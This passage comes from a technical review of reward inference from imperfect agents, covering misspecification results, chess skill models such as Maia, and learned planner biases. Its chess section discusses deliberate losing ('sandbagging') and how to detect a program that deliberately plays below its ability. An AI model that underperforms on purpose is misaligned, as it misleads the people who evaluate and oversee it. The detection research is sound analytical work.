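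These results depend on how the agent plans. Cao and colleagues assume that it maximises causal entropy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent doesn't know that the path to the park is sometimes blocked, it will go straight to the café 73% of the time under either reward. An analyst who assumes it knows about the blockage will infer the plain reward, even if the agent has the shaped one. A second environment helps only if the agent's beliefs change along with the dynamics, or if the analyst knows how those beliefs differ from the truth.

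In principle, the same approach can work for a biased agent if the analyst knows the bias exactly. Forks with different layouts can distinguish a short search depth from a preference for the near reward, and a binding booking can distinguish two goals that a naive hyperbolic discounter would pursue in the same way. But Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from false beliefs. If the planner is completely unknown, more environments don't remove the ambiguity, by Mindermann and Armstrong's argument.

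### When the planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate also consider an analyst who assumes one planner, $f$, when the agent uses another, $g$. The analyst sees the policy $g(R)$ and infers a reward $\hat{R}$ for which $f(\hat{R})$ is the same policy. They call $f$ robust to $g$ if $\hat{R}$ is always equivalent to $R$. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows when each model meets these standards, provided that the analyst has the right dynamics and discount factor.

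| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | If the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If only the weight on varied choices is wrong |

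The optimality model is fragile because it treats every action the agent takes as one of the best available, so a single kind of slip changes the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model allows for slips of any size as long as the best action remains the most common. Suppose an agent goes to its favourite café 60% of the time and to each of two others 20% of the time, even though it likes one of those two more than the other. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the favourite but wrongly infers that the agent likes the other two equally. An assistant could rely on this result while the favourite was open, but if it closed, the assistant could not use the result to choose between the other two.

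This is an advantage over the optimality model, but it doesn't cover most of the biases in the earlier examples. The café-goer walks to the closed café nine times in ten, the agent with a short search depth usually takes the smaller reward, and the naive agent regularly stops for a doughnut. In each case, the agent's most common action is not the best one by its own standards.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

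The guarantees in the table also fail if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that an error in either can change which policies are optimal, but they presumed that a small error would still give a nearly correct reward. Their 2024 paper on sensitivity shows that this isn't guaranteed.

The error is half the distance between standardized versions of the two rewards. Each reward is standardized by finding the version with the smallest Euclidean length that shaping and redistribution can produce, then rescaling it to length one. The error is 0 if the two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Ordinary distance would not work, because a reward and its double can be far apart even though they lead to the same decisions, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together.

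Skalse and Abate prove that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, the analyst can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, although a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The results cover the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, and any other model that ignores shaping or redistribution as these do.

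Shaping depends on both $\gamma$ and $P$, so it cancels only under the $\gamma$ and $P$ used to construct it. The walk through the park illustrates both cases. The direct route is always worth 10, and the table shows the value of the park route.

| Discount factor and dynamics | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$, path always open | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| $\gamma = 0.89$, path always open | 8.9 | 10.9 |
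| $\gamma = 0.9$, path blocked on 1% of attempts | 9.0 | 10.8 |

Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst thinks it is 0.89. The agent behaves the same way under the plain and shaped rewards, so the analyst infers the same reward in both cases. But at 0.89 the plain reward favours the direct route and the shaped one favours the park, so the inference must be wrong in at least one case. If two rewards that produce the same behaviour are almost one unit apart on Skalse and Abate's measure, any single estimate must be at least about half a unit from one of them.

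A smaller error in the discount factor can still reverse the preferred route if the potential is larger. With a potential of 2,000, an error of 0.001 is enough. Using the correct discount factor later, when planning with the inferred reward, doesn't help either, because rewards that differ by shaping at 0.89 are indistinguishable under the analyst's model but can favour different routes at 0.9.

The shaped reward has the structure of a loan. Compared with the plain reward, the agent receives 180 when it sets out for the park and repays 200 one step later. The loan breaks even at $\gamma = 0.9$ and is profitable at $\gamma = 0.89$. Although the theorem concerns the worst case, we would expect small errors about the agent's patience to matter whenever large benefits and large costs nearly cancel over time.

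If the analyst can rule out such rewards, the damage may be much smaller. Suppose the analyst knows that only reaching the café is rewarded, and sees the agent choose as if the direct route were better by 1. Assuming $\gamma = 0.89$, the analyst infers that coffee is worth 9.1 instead of 10. Even assuming 0.95 gives 20, which is too high but still favours the direct route. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the analyst must then be sure that the true reward is among those that remain.

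Skalse and Abate also show that under any continuous observation model, including the Boltzmann model, a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose one agent values A at 0.01 more than B and another values B at 0.01 more than A. With $\beta = 1$, the first chooses A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. The agents behave almost identically, but Skalse and Abate's measure treats their rewards as maximally different because it doesn't account for the strength of a preference. This seems too strict for many purposes, since each agent would lose only 0.01 if an assistant confused it with the other. Skalse and Abate accept that their measure is demanding and that a different one might allow weaker guarantees.

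### Small errors in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound on the reward error. They report that experiments with simulated and human data, in discrete and continuous control tasks, support their theory.

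Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Many of Hong and colleagues' results also require strong log-concavity, meaning roughly that the likelihood falls steeply in every direction from its peak. Shaping violates this condition because we can raise the park's potential as much as we like without changing the likelihood. Finally, Hong and colleagues measure the error by ordinary distance.

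The two sets of results are compatible. If the reward can vary freely across states and actions, it can change in some directions without affecting the fit to the data, and a small error in the model of the person can move the estimate far in those directions. The data may determine every parameter if the reward has only a few well-chosen ones, such as the value of coffee. Whether a more accurate model of a person will help therefore depends partly on how much the analyst already knows about the form of the reward.

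*Human irrationality*, whose simulations showed how badly the Boltzmann model handles a short-sighted agent, also tests models that are only partly wrong. When the analyst assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter, the inference was in many cases much better than under the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was a significant improvement. People who build models of bias by hand may therefore not need exact values. But the Boltzmann estimates were very poor, so estimates that are much better can still be inaccurate.

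The same paper finds that a biased agent can reveal more about its reward than an optimal one, as long as the analyst models the bias correctly. In the doughnut shop example, if the doughnut is worth 6, a perfectly patient agent that walks to the café reveals only that the café is worth more than 6. The naive hyperbolic discounter that set out for the café but stopped for a doughnut revealed more, since its walk implies that the café is worth between 8 and 18.

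### Feasible rewards without an optimal agent

An analyst who has no trustworthy model of an agent's errors can aim for something weaker, which is to rule out rewards under which its behaviour would be too bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this approach for several imperfect agents. For each agent $k$, the analyst states a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. A reward $R$ is feasible if, for every agent,

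$$\max_{d} \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \;\le\; \epsilon_k$$

Here $d_k(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that agent $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the maximum is over all shares that a policy could produce. Rewards are never negative and sum to one over all states and actions, which fixes the scale of the bounds. The analyst can find the feasible rewards by linear programming without specifying why an agent makes errors or which errors are more likely.

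Adding an agent never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new agent spends enough time on combinations of state and action that no earlier agent covered and its bound is small enough. If the earlier agents covered 100 combinations and the new one spends half its time on others, a bound below 0.005 is sufficient.

They also bound how badly an optimal agent could score under any reward that remains feasible. One bound is small if some mixture of the observed agents behaves almost optimally, with small stated losses, so several specialists together could stand in for an expert. Another bound works even if no agent is close to optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward it requires an agent whose behaviour rules that reward out and whose stated bound is nearly exact.

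Kim and colleagues construct examples in which two standard approaches still have a fixed error as the first of these bounds approaches zero. One approach is a maximum-entropy model with a different $\beta$ for each agent, and the other learns from rankings of the agents. They report that their method outperformed the baselines in experiments with grid worlds and language model fine-tuning.

The approach replaces a model of the agent's errors with a limit on the total reward lost through them, and the analyst has to know that limit. Suppose the only options are a locked door and coffee at the open café, and the true reward is 1 for coffee and 0 for the door. Someone who goes to the locked door nine times in ten loses 0.9. If the analyst correctly sets the limit at 0.9, every possible reward remains feasible, so the analyst learns nothing about the reward from the behaviour. If the analyst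 sets it at 0.1, coffee can be worth no more than 0.56, which rules out its true value of 1.

A second person who knows about the closure and goes to the open café 88% of the time loses only 0.12. With the correct bounds for both people, coffee must be worth at least 0.43. Adding a third person who never went to the locked door would raise this minimum only to 0.5, where the two options are equally good. As in Ng and Russell's original method, a constant reward always fits, so Kim and colleagues have to add criteria to choose a useful reward from those that fit.

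## Measuring skill in chess and other games when the goal is known

An analyst who already knows an agent's goal can use the agent's behavior to measure its errors instead of to infer the goal. Chess suits this well because most players are trying to win, websites keep records of hundreds of millions of games, and chess programs, called engines, are so much stronger than people that they can estimate how much each move worsens a player's position. Players also have an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. Masters are usually above 2200, and recent world champions have been around 2800.

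### Skill from the quality of moves

Because an Elo rating depends on results, it depends partly on luck, such as an opponent's blunder. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, estimate skill from the moves instead. They used a strong engine, Rybka 3, to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position, in units of a pawn. If the best move is worth $e_0$ and another move is worth $e_i$, the size of the error is

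$$\delta_i = \int_{e_i}^{e_0} \frac{dx}{1+|x|}$$

An error of half a pawn counts as 0.41 in an equal position, but as only 0.18 if it reduces a lead of 2 pawns to 1.5. Regan and Haworth chose this scale because players make larger errors when one side is ahead. If $p_0$ is the probability of the best move, the probability $p_i$ of every other move follows from

$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

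Regan and Haworth represent a player's skill with two numbers, sensitivity $s$ and consistency $c$. A player with a low $s$ notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high $c$ rarely makes large errors. Regan and Haworth fitted both numbers to games between players with nearly equal ratings. The table shows some of their results for 2006 to 2009.

| Elo rating | $s$ | $c$ | Plays the engine's first choice | Average error |
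|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Suppose a player in an equal position has only two legal moves, and one is half a pawn worse than the other. According to the formula, a 2700 player picks the better move 83% of the time and a 1600 player 74% of the time.

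The fitted numbers for a given rating were almost the same in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Regan and Haworth take this as evidence that ratings have not inflated. It also suggests that the method measures something stable, at least across thousands of moves. Estimates for one player at one event are much less certain. In his talk *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan analyses a 1979 tournament in which Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place. Karpov had the better sensitivity and Tal the better consistency. Their moves implied ratings of 2625 for Karpov and 2730 for Tal, but with error margins of 155 and 185 points, so 18 games each were too few to show who had played better.

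Like the Boltzmann model, this model does not account for how hard an error is to see and treats successive moves as independent, although Regan and Haworth acknowledge that a player's moves often belong to a plan.

### Which mistakes people make

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether a chess engine imitates weak players better when it searches less deeply, and found that it generally does not. Using games from the website Lichess, they limited the engine Stockfish to depths from 1 to 15 and counted how often it chose the move that the person had played. It matched 33% to 41% of moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Early versions of Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, were not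 especially good at imitating weak players either. The strongest version of Leela matched up to 46% of moves.

A likely reason is that a depth-limited engine still evaluates positions like an expert and never overlooks a move within its depth. Weak players evaluate positions less accurately and do overlook moves, so van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a heuristic and a lapse rate as well as a search depth.

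McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg instead trained neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one rating range. The versions matched 46% to 53% of moves, and each was most accurate for players close to the ratings it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders. This is evidence that people's mistakes have a pattern that a network can learn. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes part of this pattern. It compared Maia's moves with Leela's and found that Maia prefers captures and checks, as people do. But Maia didn't avoid backward moves, although people tend to overlook them.

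*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games. One of these, Allie, processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

| Model | Moves predicted | Uses earlier positions or moves | Searches ahead |
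|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | No | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie | 55.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes | No |

The most accurate models use the game's history as well as its current position. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they gave Maia-3 the previous seven positions. Earlier moves can reveal a plan or a weakness, which is a good reason to doubt that a player's errors are independent. No model could get close to 100% accuracy, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the accuracy measure for ignoring this variability.

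These networks model a typical player at each rating. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on one person's games improves accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but requires at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the ordinary Maia is often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which needs fewer games from the new player. It first learns from a set of players with about 2,500 games each, then finds which of them the new player resembles. *Matilda* models how an individual differs from the typical player of the same rating, to separate style from strength.

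The developers of the Go engine KataGo trained a similar network to predict human moves from the player's strength and the era of the game. The era matters because, as *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes, people have adopted techniques that AI programs favour. An error model fitted to old games can therefore go out of date even if the goal and the rules stay the same.

### Search as a measure of skill

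Maia doesn't separate a player's intuition from their calculation. Jacob and colleagues try to separate the two by applying their latent inference budget model to chess. They first trained a network on about 6 million human moves to predict likely moves and who will win. Their model of a player starts from the likely moves and explores continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the lines that look most promising. The budget is the number of positions the search adds to its tree, so with a budget of zero the model only imitates people.

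Imitation alone predicted 42.1% of moves. A fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.6%, and a separate distribution of budgets for each rating group raised it to 44.2%. Another model, which fitted how closely the search follows the initial suggestions, reached 43.8%. With about 12,000 test moves, each figure has a standard error of nearly half a percentage point, so the 0.4-point advantage over that model is small.

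The inferred budgets were larger for players with higher ratings, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time. We would expect this if stronger players search more and people think harder when they have the time or need to. But websites usually pair players of similar strength, so the trend for opponents may partly reflect the players' own ratings. People also choose which time limit to play with, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues assigned the time limits in their experiment.

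McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that tree search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Jacob and colleagues, because they used a weaker network and a kind of search that stays closer to human moves. Search added only 0.2 percentage points to Allie's accuracy, which suggests that a good network can learn the usual results of human calculation without doing the calculation. Predicting a player's moves accurately therefore doesn't show how much the player searched.

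### Players who aren't trying to win the game

All of these skill estimates depend on the assumption that the player wants to win, but some players don't. Outlook India's *Sandbagging In Chess Explained* (2025) reports that the international chess federation, FIDE, banned a former prodigy, Li Haoyu, for six months after he lost 13 games in a row. Chess.com's *What is a Sandbagger?* explains that players often lose on purpose to lower their ratings, so they can enter tournaments against weaker opponents and win prizes.

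Regan and Haworth's model can't represent a player who reliably picks worse moves, because its formula never makes a worse move more likely than a better one. If someone with two legal moves picks the worse one 90% of the time, the closest fit is a player who chooses at random. Finding the worse move that reliably takes skill, but the fit assigns the player none. Collins and colleagues similarly use random moves to represent an unmotivated player.

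A player who loses on purpose more carefully looks like an ordinary weak player. Suppose a player rated 2700 deliberately picks the worse of two moves 12% of the time and otherwise plays normally. The table shows how often this player and an honest player rated 1600 would pick the better move in an equal position, according to Regan and Haworth's formula.

| Difference between the moves | Honest 1600 player | 2700 player losing on purpose |
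|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pawns | 63% | 60% |
| 0.5 pawns | 74% | 73% |
| 3 pawns | 85% | 84% |

The two are nearly the same at every size of error. An analyst who assumes both want to win will give them similar ratings.

A player who wants a draw is also easy to underrate. Suppose a safe move guarantees a draw, while a risky one wins 60% of the time and loses otherwise. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the risky move is worth 0.6 points on average and the safe one 0.5. But a player who needs only half a point to win the tournament should choose the safe move, and the skill model counts that choice as an error. *The Swiss Gambit* (2023) describes tournaments in which a player may even gain by drawing or losing an early game, because the next opponents will then be weaker.

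A player who sets a trap wants to win but thinks the opponent may miss the best reply. Suppose a trap leaves the player half a pawn behind if the opponent finds the right reply and three pawns ahead if not, while the best ordinary move keeps the game equal. The trap is the better choice if the opponent will miss that reply more than one time in seven, but an engine that scores moves against the best reply counts it as an error of half a pawn. Regan acknowledges in another talk, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, that his ratings may give too much weight to accuracy and too little to the problems a player sets for the opponent. Maia could help by estimating how likely an opponent of a given rating is to fall for the trap.

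### Which errors could reveal a different goal

The flaw in an honest mistake should usually be hard to see, as when a move looks good two steps ahead but loses a piece on the fourth. A strong player who repeatedly makes moves that look bad at once is more suspicious. Regan and Haworth propose a version of their model that could help detect deliberate mistakes. In it, a player's choices depend on evaluations at several search depths, with more weight on the shallow ones for weaker players. An analyst can also use Maia to check whether players with the same rating often make the same mistake in the same position.

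The timing of errors may also be evidence about a player's goal. Suppose a player usually finds the better move 83% of the time when half a pawn is at stake. Against one opponent, the player gets eight such chances and takes only two. If the choices were independent and the player was trying as hard as usual, a result this bad would happen about one time in 2,000. The player may have had a different goal, but illness could also explain the result, and an analyst who checks hundreds of opponents should expect some strange results by chance. The case for a different goal would be stronger if the errors appeared only when the player had something to gain from losing.

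Moul and Nye (2009) used incentives in this way in *Did the Soviets collude?*, which asks whether Soviet players deliberately drew with each other to save their effort for foreign opponents. They concluded that results from the decades after the war fit collusion better than honest competition. In their simulations of five major tournaments, the Soviet players' clean sweep had a probability of 60% with collusion and 25% without it, so the sweep alone is weak evidence, favouring collusion by only 2.4 to 1.

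*Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) examines Bobby Fischer's claim that a run of moves to light squares showed that Karpov and Garry Kasparov had rigged a game. The test is whether the moves in the run were worse than those outside it. A player whose real goal was to move to light squares would have to give up good moves to dark squares. If the light-square moves were also the best moves, they provide no evidence of another goal.

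Small changes in behaviour are hard to detect. FIDE uses Regan's method to look for players whose moves are much better than expected for their ratings, as Oxera's *Computer move?* explains. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) simulated cheaters who ask an engine for help only in the hardest positions. Over 40 games, a test based on move quality had almost no chance of catching someone who got help with five moves per game (about one move in eight). With 12 moves per game, the chance was 79%. Someone who wants to lose may need only one deliberate mistake per game, although a large mistake is easier to notice than a good move.

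If the observed agent is a program, the analyst can also interfere with the game, for example by replacing some of the program's moves with random ones. A weak program that was trying to win would get worse results, but a strong program aiming for a particular low rating would have to play its other moves better to keep that rating.

A test based on ordinary play can't distinguish a weak player from a perfect imitation of one. Maia-2, for example, can play like a beginner while representing much of what it needs to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting.

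They then retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in new positions involving the same concept. A final layer trained only at the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings. The information for a good move was therefore present when the network blundered. But Maia-2 was trained to predict weak players' moves, so this isn't evidence that it intended to lose. The result also doesn't show that weak human players know the concepts they fail to act on.

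### Using the error model when the goal is unknown

Researchers who assume that players want to win can learn from data how often people err, in which positions and by how much. Regan and Haworth expect their method to transfer to other fields, provided that there is an authoritative rating of each option. No such rating exists when the goal is unknown, so the analyst would have to calculate the value of every option under each possible goal, then find the goal that makes the person's errors look most like the errors people make in chess.

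This could work for the same player in the same game. An analyst with thousands of a player's ordinary games could compare how well "wants to win" and "wants a draw" explain a suspicious one. For a different task, one problem is that $s$ is measured in pawns, and the chess data don't show how many pawns a cup of coffee is worth. As with $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model, the analyst also can't tell whether a player cares little or notices little.

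People also err in different ways in different tasks. The participants in Collins and colleagues' study seemed to look only one step ahead in unfamiliar games, so an error model based on experienced players would not suit them. Maia is even more specific to its task, since a preference for captures and checks has no obvious counterpart outside chess.

Maia also has no separate component for the goal. It learns which moves people make, and would learn to lose if enough people in its data played to lose. An analyst therefore can't give it a new goal while keeping the errors it has learned. Jacob and colleagues' model allows this change in principle, because its search takes the value of each position as an input. In chess, however, they inferred only budgets and didn't test whether those budgets help to identify an unknown goal.

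## Learning an agent's biases together with its reward

An analyst who wants to change an agent's goal while keeping the mistakes learned from data needs a learned planner that takes a reward function as input. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and three colleagues, presents such a planner, built to test whether an analyst can infer rewards without assuming in advance which bias the agent has.

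One example from the literature is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes too late. The student probably underestimated the work. But if we allow only for random noise, we can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. If we assume hyperbolic discounting, we might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that acted on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

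### A planner that can be trained

Shah and colleagues represent the planner with a value iteration network. Ordinary value iteration gives each state a rough value and improves it by repeating one update:

$$V(s) \;\leftarrow\; \max_a \Bigl[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

On a grid, a move only reaches nearby squares, so each value iteration update takes a weighted sum over the squares around a given square for each action, then picks the best action. Some layers of an image-recognition network do the same kind of calculation. The value iteration network performs ten such updates, but it learns the weights from data instead of taking them from the real dynamics. It can therefore learn, for example, to plan as if moves were safer than they are.

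Let $f_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$, $w_i$ the layout of grid $i$, $R_i$ the reward there and $\pi_i$ the agent's observed policy. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{s,a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \ln f_\theta(a \mid s;\, w_i, R_i)$$

Because every step of the network is differentiable, the analyst can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would affect the fit. If the rewards are known, gradient descent can adjust the weights until the planner matches the behaviour. If the planner is already trained, gradient descent can adjust the rewards alone or the rewards and weights together.

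If the planner and the reward are both adjusted without further assumptions, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies, since for any reward some planner would explain the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, and they penalise large weights to keep the planner simple. This still doesn't rule out an agent that has the opposite reward and plans to minimise it, so they need another assumption and try two candidates.

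One algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 grids in which the analyst knows the agent's rewards, then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards in another 1,000. The normative assumption is that the analyst is right about what the agent wants in the 7,000 grids, which is true by construction in a simulation.

The other algorithm assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses the trained network as a planner to make an initial estimate of the rewards. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 observed policies. The assumption affects only the starting point, because the final stage does not penalise the planner for moving away from optimality.

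The starting point matters when fitting the café-goer's record, in which the product of $\beta$ and the value gap is 2.2. A $\beta$ of 1.66 with a gap of 1.32 fits, and so does a $\beta$ of −1.66 with a gap of −1.32, in which case the agent usually picks the option it likes less. If the gap starts at zero, gradient descent with small steps reaches the positive pair when $\beta$ starts at 1 and the negative pair when $\beta$ starts at −1.

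### How much reward they recovered

The test environments were random 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares had a positive or negative reward, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The six kinds of simulated agent were an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated how reliable its moves were, and one that underestimated this. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model, making twelve agents.

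Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the attainable true reward the resulting policy collected. For comparison, they also inferred rewards using the same network trained to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent, regardless of what the observed agent was like. The table also includes an exact planner, and its last column shows how often each method predicted the agent's next move.

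| Method | Reward recovered, all agents (%) | Reward recovered, optimal agent (%) | Moves predicted, optimal agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Train both from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Train both without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
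| Exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

On average, learning the planner from known rewards or by joint training from a near-optimal start beats both fixed assumptions, but most of the advantage comes from handling noise. For the six agents without noise, the optimality assumption and the two learning methods each recover 87% of the reward on average. For the six noisy agents, the optimality assumption recovers only 47%, compared with 85% for the Boltzmann assumption, 86% for joint training and 92% for learning from known rewards. An analyst who knew only whether the agent was noisy could have picked the better fixed assumption and done about as well as joint training.

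Learning a systematic bias helps most clearly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Using known rewards raises the share recovered from about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption to about 99%.

Shah and colleagues suggest a reason why bias without noise mattered so little. If the agent eventually reaches the best square, an analyst who assumes optimality can identify it, and going there and staying collects nearly all the attainable reward. The score is therefore a weak test of whether a method valued the other six squares correctly. It might be much lower for a bias that keeps the agent away from the best square altogether.

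The exact planner is ordinary value iteration, smoothed slightly so that gradient descent works. On the optimal agent it recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a bias helps much less than planning with a neural network hurts. This holds for the agents without noise, where the exact planner averages 96%. On the noisy agents it averages 48%, so over all twelve agents it does worse than either successful learning method. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise would probably do better, but the comparison doesn't include one.

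All of these agents were simulated, and each supplied 8,000 policies, far more than any person could demonstrate. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may use different shortcuts in different tasks.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

The last column of the table, taken from the paper's appendix, measures how well each method predicted agents' moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. Joint training without the near-optimal start made the best predictions for all twelve agents but recovered almost none of the reward. For the optimal agent, the exact planner recovered almost all of the reward but made the worst predictions. An analyst who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that learned least about the reward.

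Part of the exact planner's low score is due to ties. From many squares, several moves are equally good, so even a perfect estimate of the reward doesn't determine which one the agent takes. A network may learn how the simulated agent breaks ties, but the exact planner can't.

Each grid's reward is 196 numbers, one per square. Without the near-optimal start, training can turn these numbers into any code that helps the network predict moves, even one that only that network can decode. This seems a likely explanation for the 2.6%. The results didn't vary widely between runs, as they would have if the 2.6% came from some runs finding the true goal and others finding its exact opposite.

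This is a measured case of a model that predicts well with the wrong goal, which Steinhardt and Evans could only imagine. Moving the walls is a reasonable test of whether a model has learned something general, and this model passed. The error shows up only when someone plans for the inferred reward with a different planner, which an assistant has to do to avoid repeating the person's mistakes.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

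Other methods learn narrower kinds of error. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution covers errors that a person repeats, as when the commuter keeps taking the same slow route. The distribution is hard to compute because it assigns a probability to every possible policy, so they approximate it with a neural network. The network takes the state and a random vector $z$ as inputs, and each value of $z$ produces a different policy.

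Training pushes these policies towards high returns. It also keeps them varied by penalising the network when a second network can tell its policies from random ones. Once the person starts to act, the model gives more weight to the values of $z$ that fit their actions. In a simple grid, one part of $z$ came to represent which way the agent walks round an obstacle, so after an agent went right once, the model predicted that it would go right the next time.

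In Overcooked, the model needed less than three minutes of one person's play to predict their moves nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of many other games. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to cooperate with a simulated human partner, and the policy distribution produced better programs than the Boltzmann model did. But letting a program remember its partner's earlier moves made little difference, so this result doesn't show that adapting to a partner's habits helped.

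The normative assumption is that people are close to optimal, so policies with higher returns are more probable. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model fails to predict behavior even when the reward is known, an analyst can't use it to infer the right reward. They expect their more accurate model to infer rewards better, but leave testing this to future work. Shah and colleagues' results show that better predictions don't guarantee better reward inference. In Laidlaw and Dragan's model, however, a fixed formula connects the reward to the policy, so training can't turn the reward into an arbitrary code.

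Suppose the commuter picks a route once and sticks to it, and one route is better by one unit of $\beta J$. Four days on route A then favour the hypothesis that A is better over the hypothesis that B is better by only 2.7 to 1, and a hundred days favour it no more strongly. If the commuter instead made a fresh Boltzmann choice every day, with a gap of one unit each time, four days on A would favour it by 55 to 1. Under the policy distribution, a habit is a single choice, so the analyst has to observe the commuter in different situations to learn more.

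### Agents that are still learning

A commuter may also change routes after finding out how long each one takes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates agents that start without knowing what their actions are worth and learn from the rewards they receive.

In their simplest example, an agent chooses twice between two buttons, each of which gives it an apple or a banana at random. An agent that knows the outcome is random has no reason to prefer either button, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. Suppose the fruit it likes is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and $\beta = 1$. After getting an apple from its first press, a learner that doesn't know the outcome is random will press the same button again 73% of the time if it likes apples and 27% of the time if it prefers bananas.

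A learner's behavior can distinguish rewards that potential shaping would otherwise make indistinguishable. Giles and Chan constructed four shaped rewards, and a Boltzmann agent behaves identically under all four. When the agent was instead a learner with $\beta = 5$, the inferred probability of the true reward came close to 1 within 500 episodes. This works because shaping changes the rewards that the agent receives as it learns.

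The analyst has to know whether the agent is learning. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%, an analyst who mistook a learner for a fixed agent, or vice versa, gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 episodes. Assuming the wrong parameters for the learning process did much less harm in most cases.

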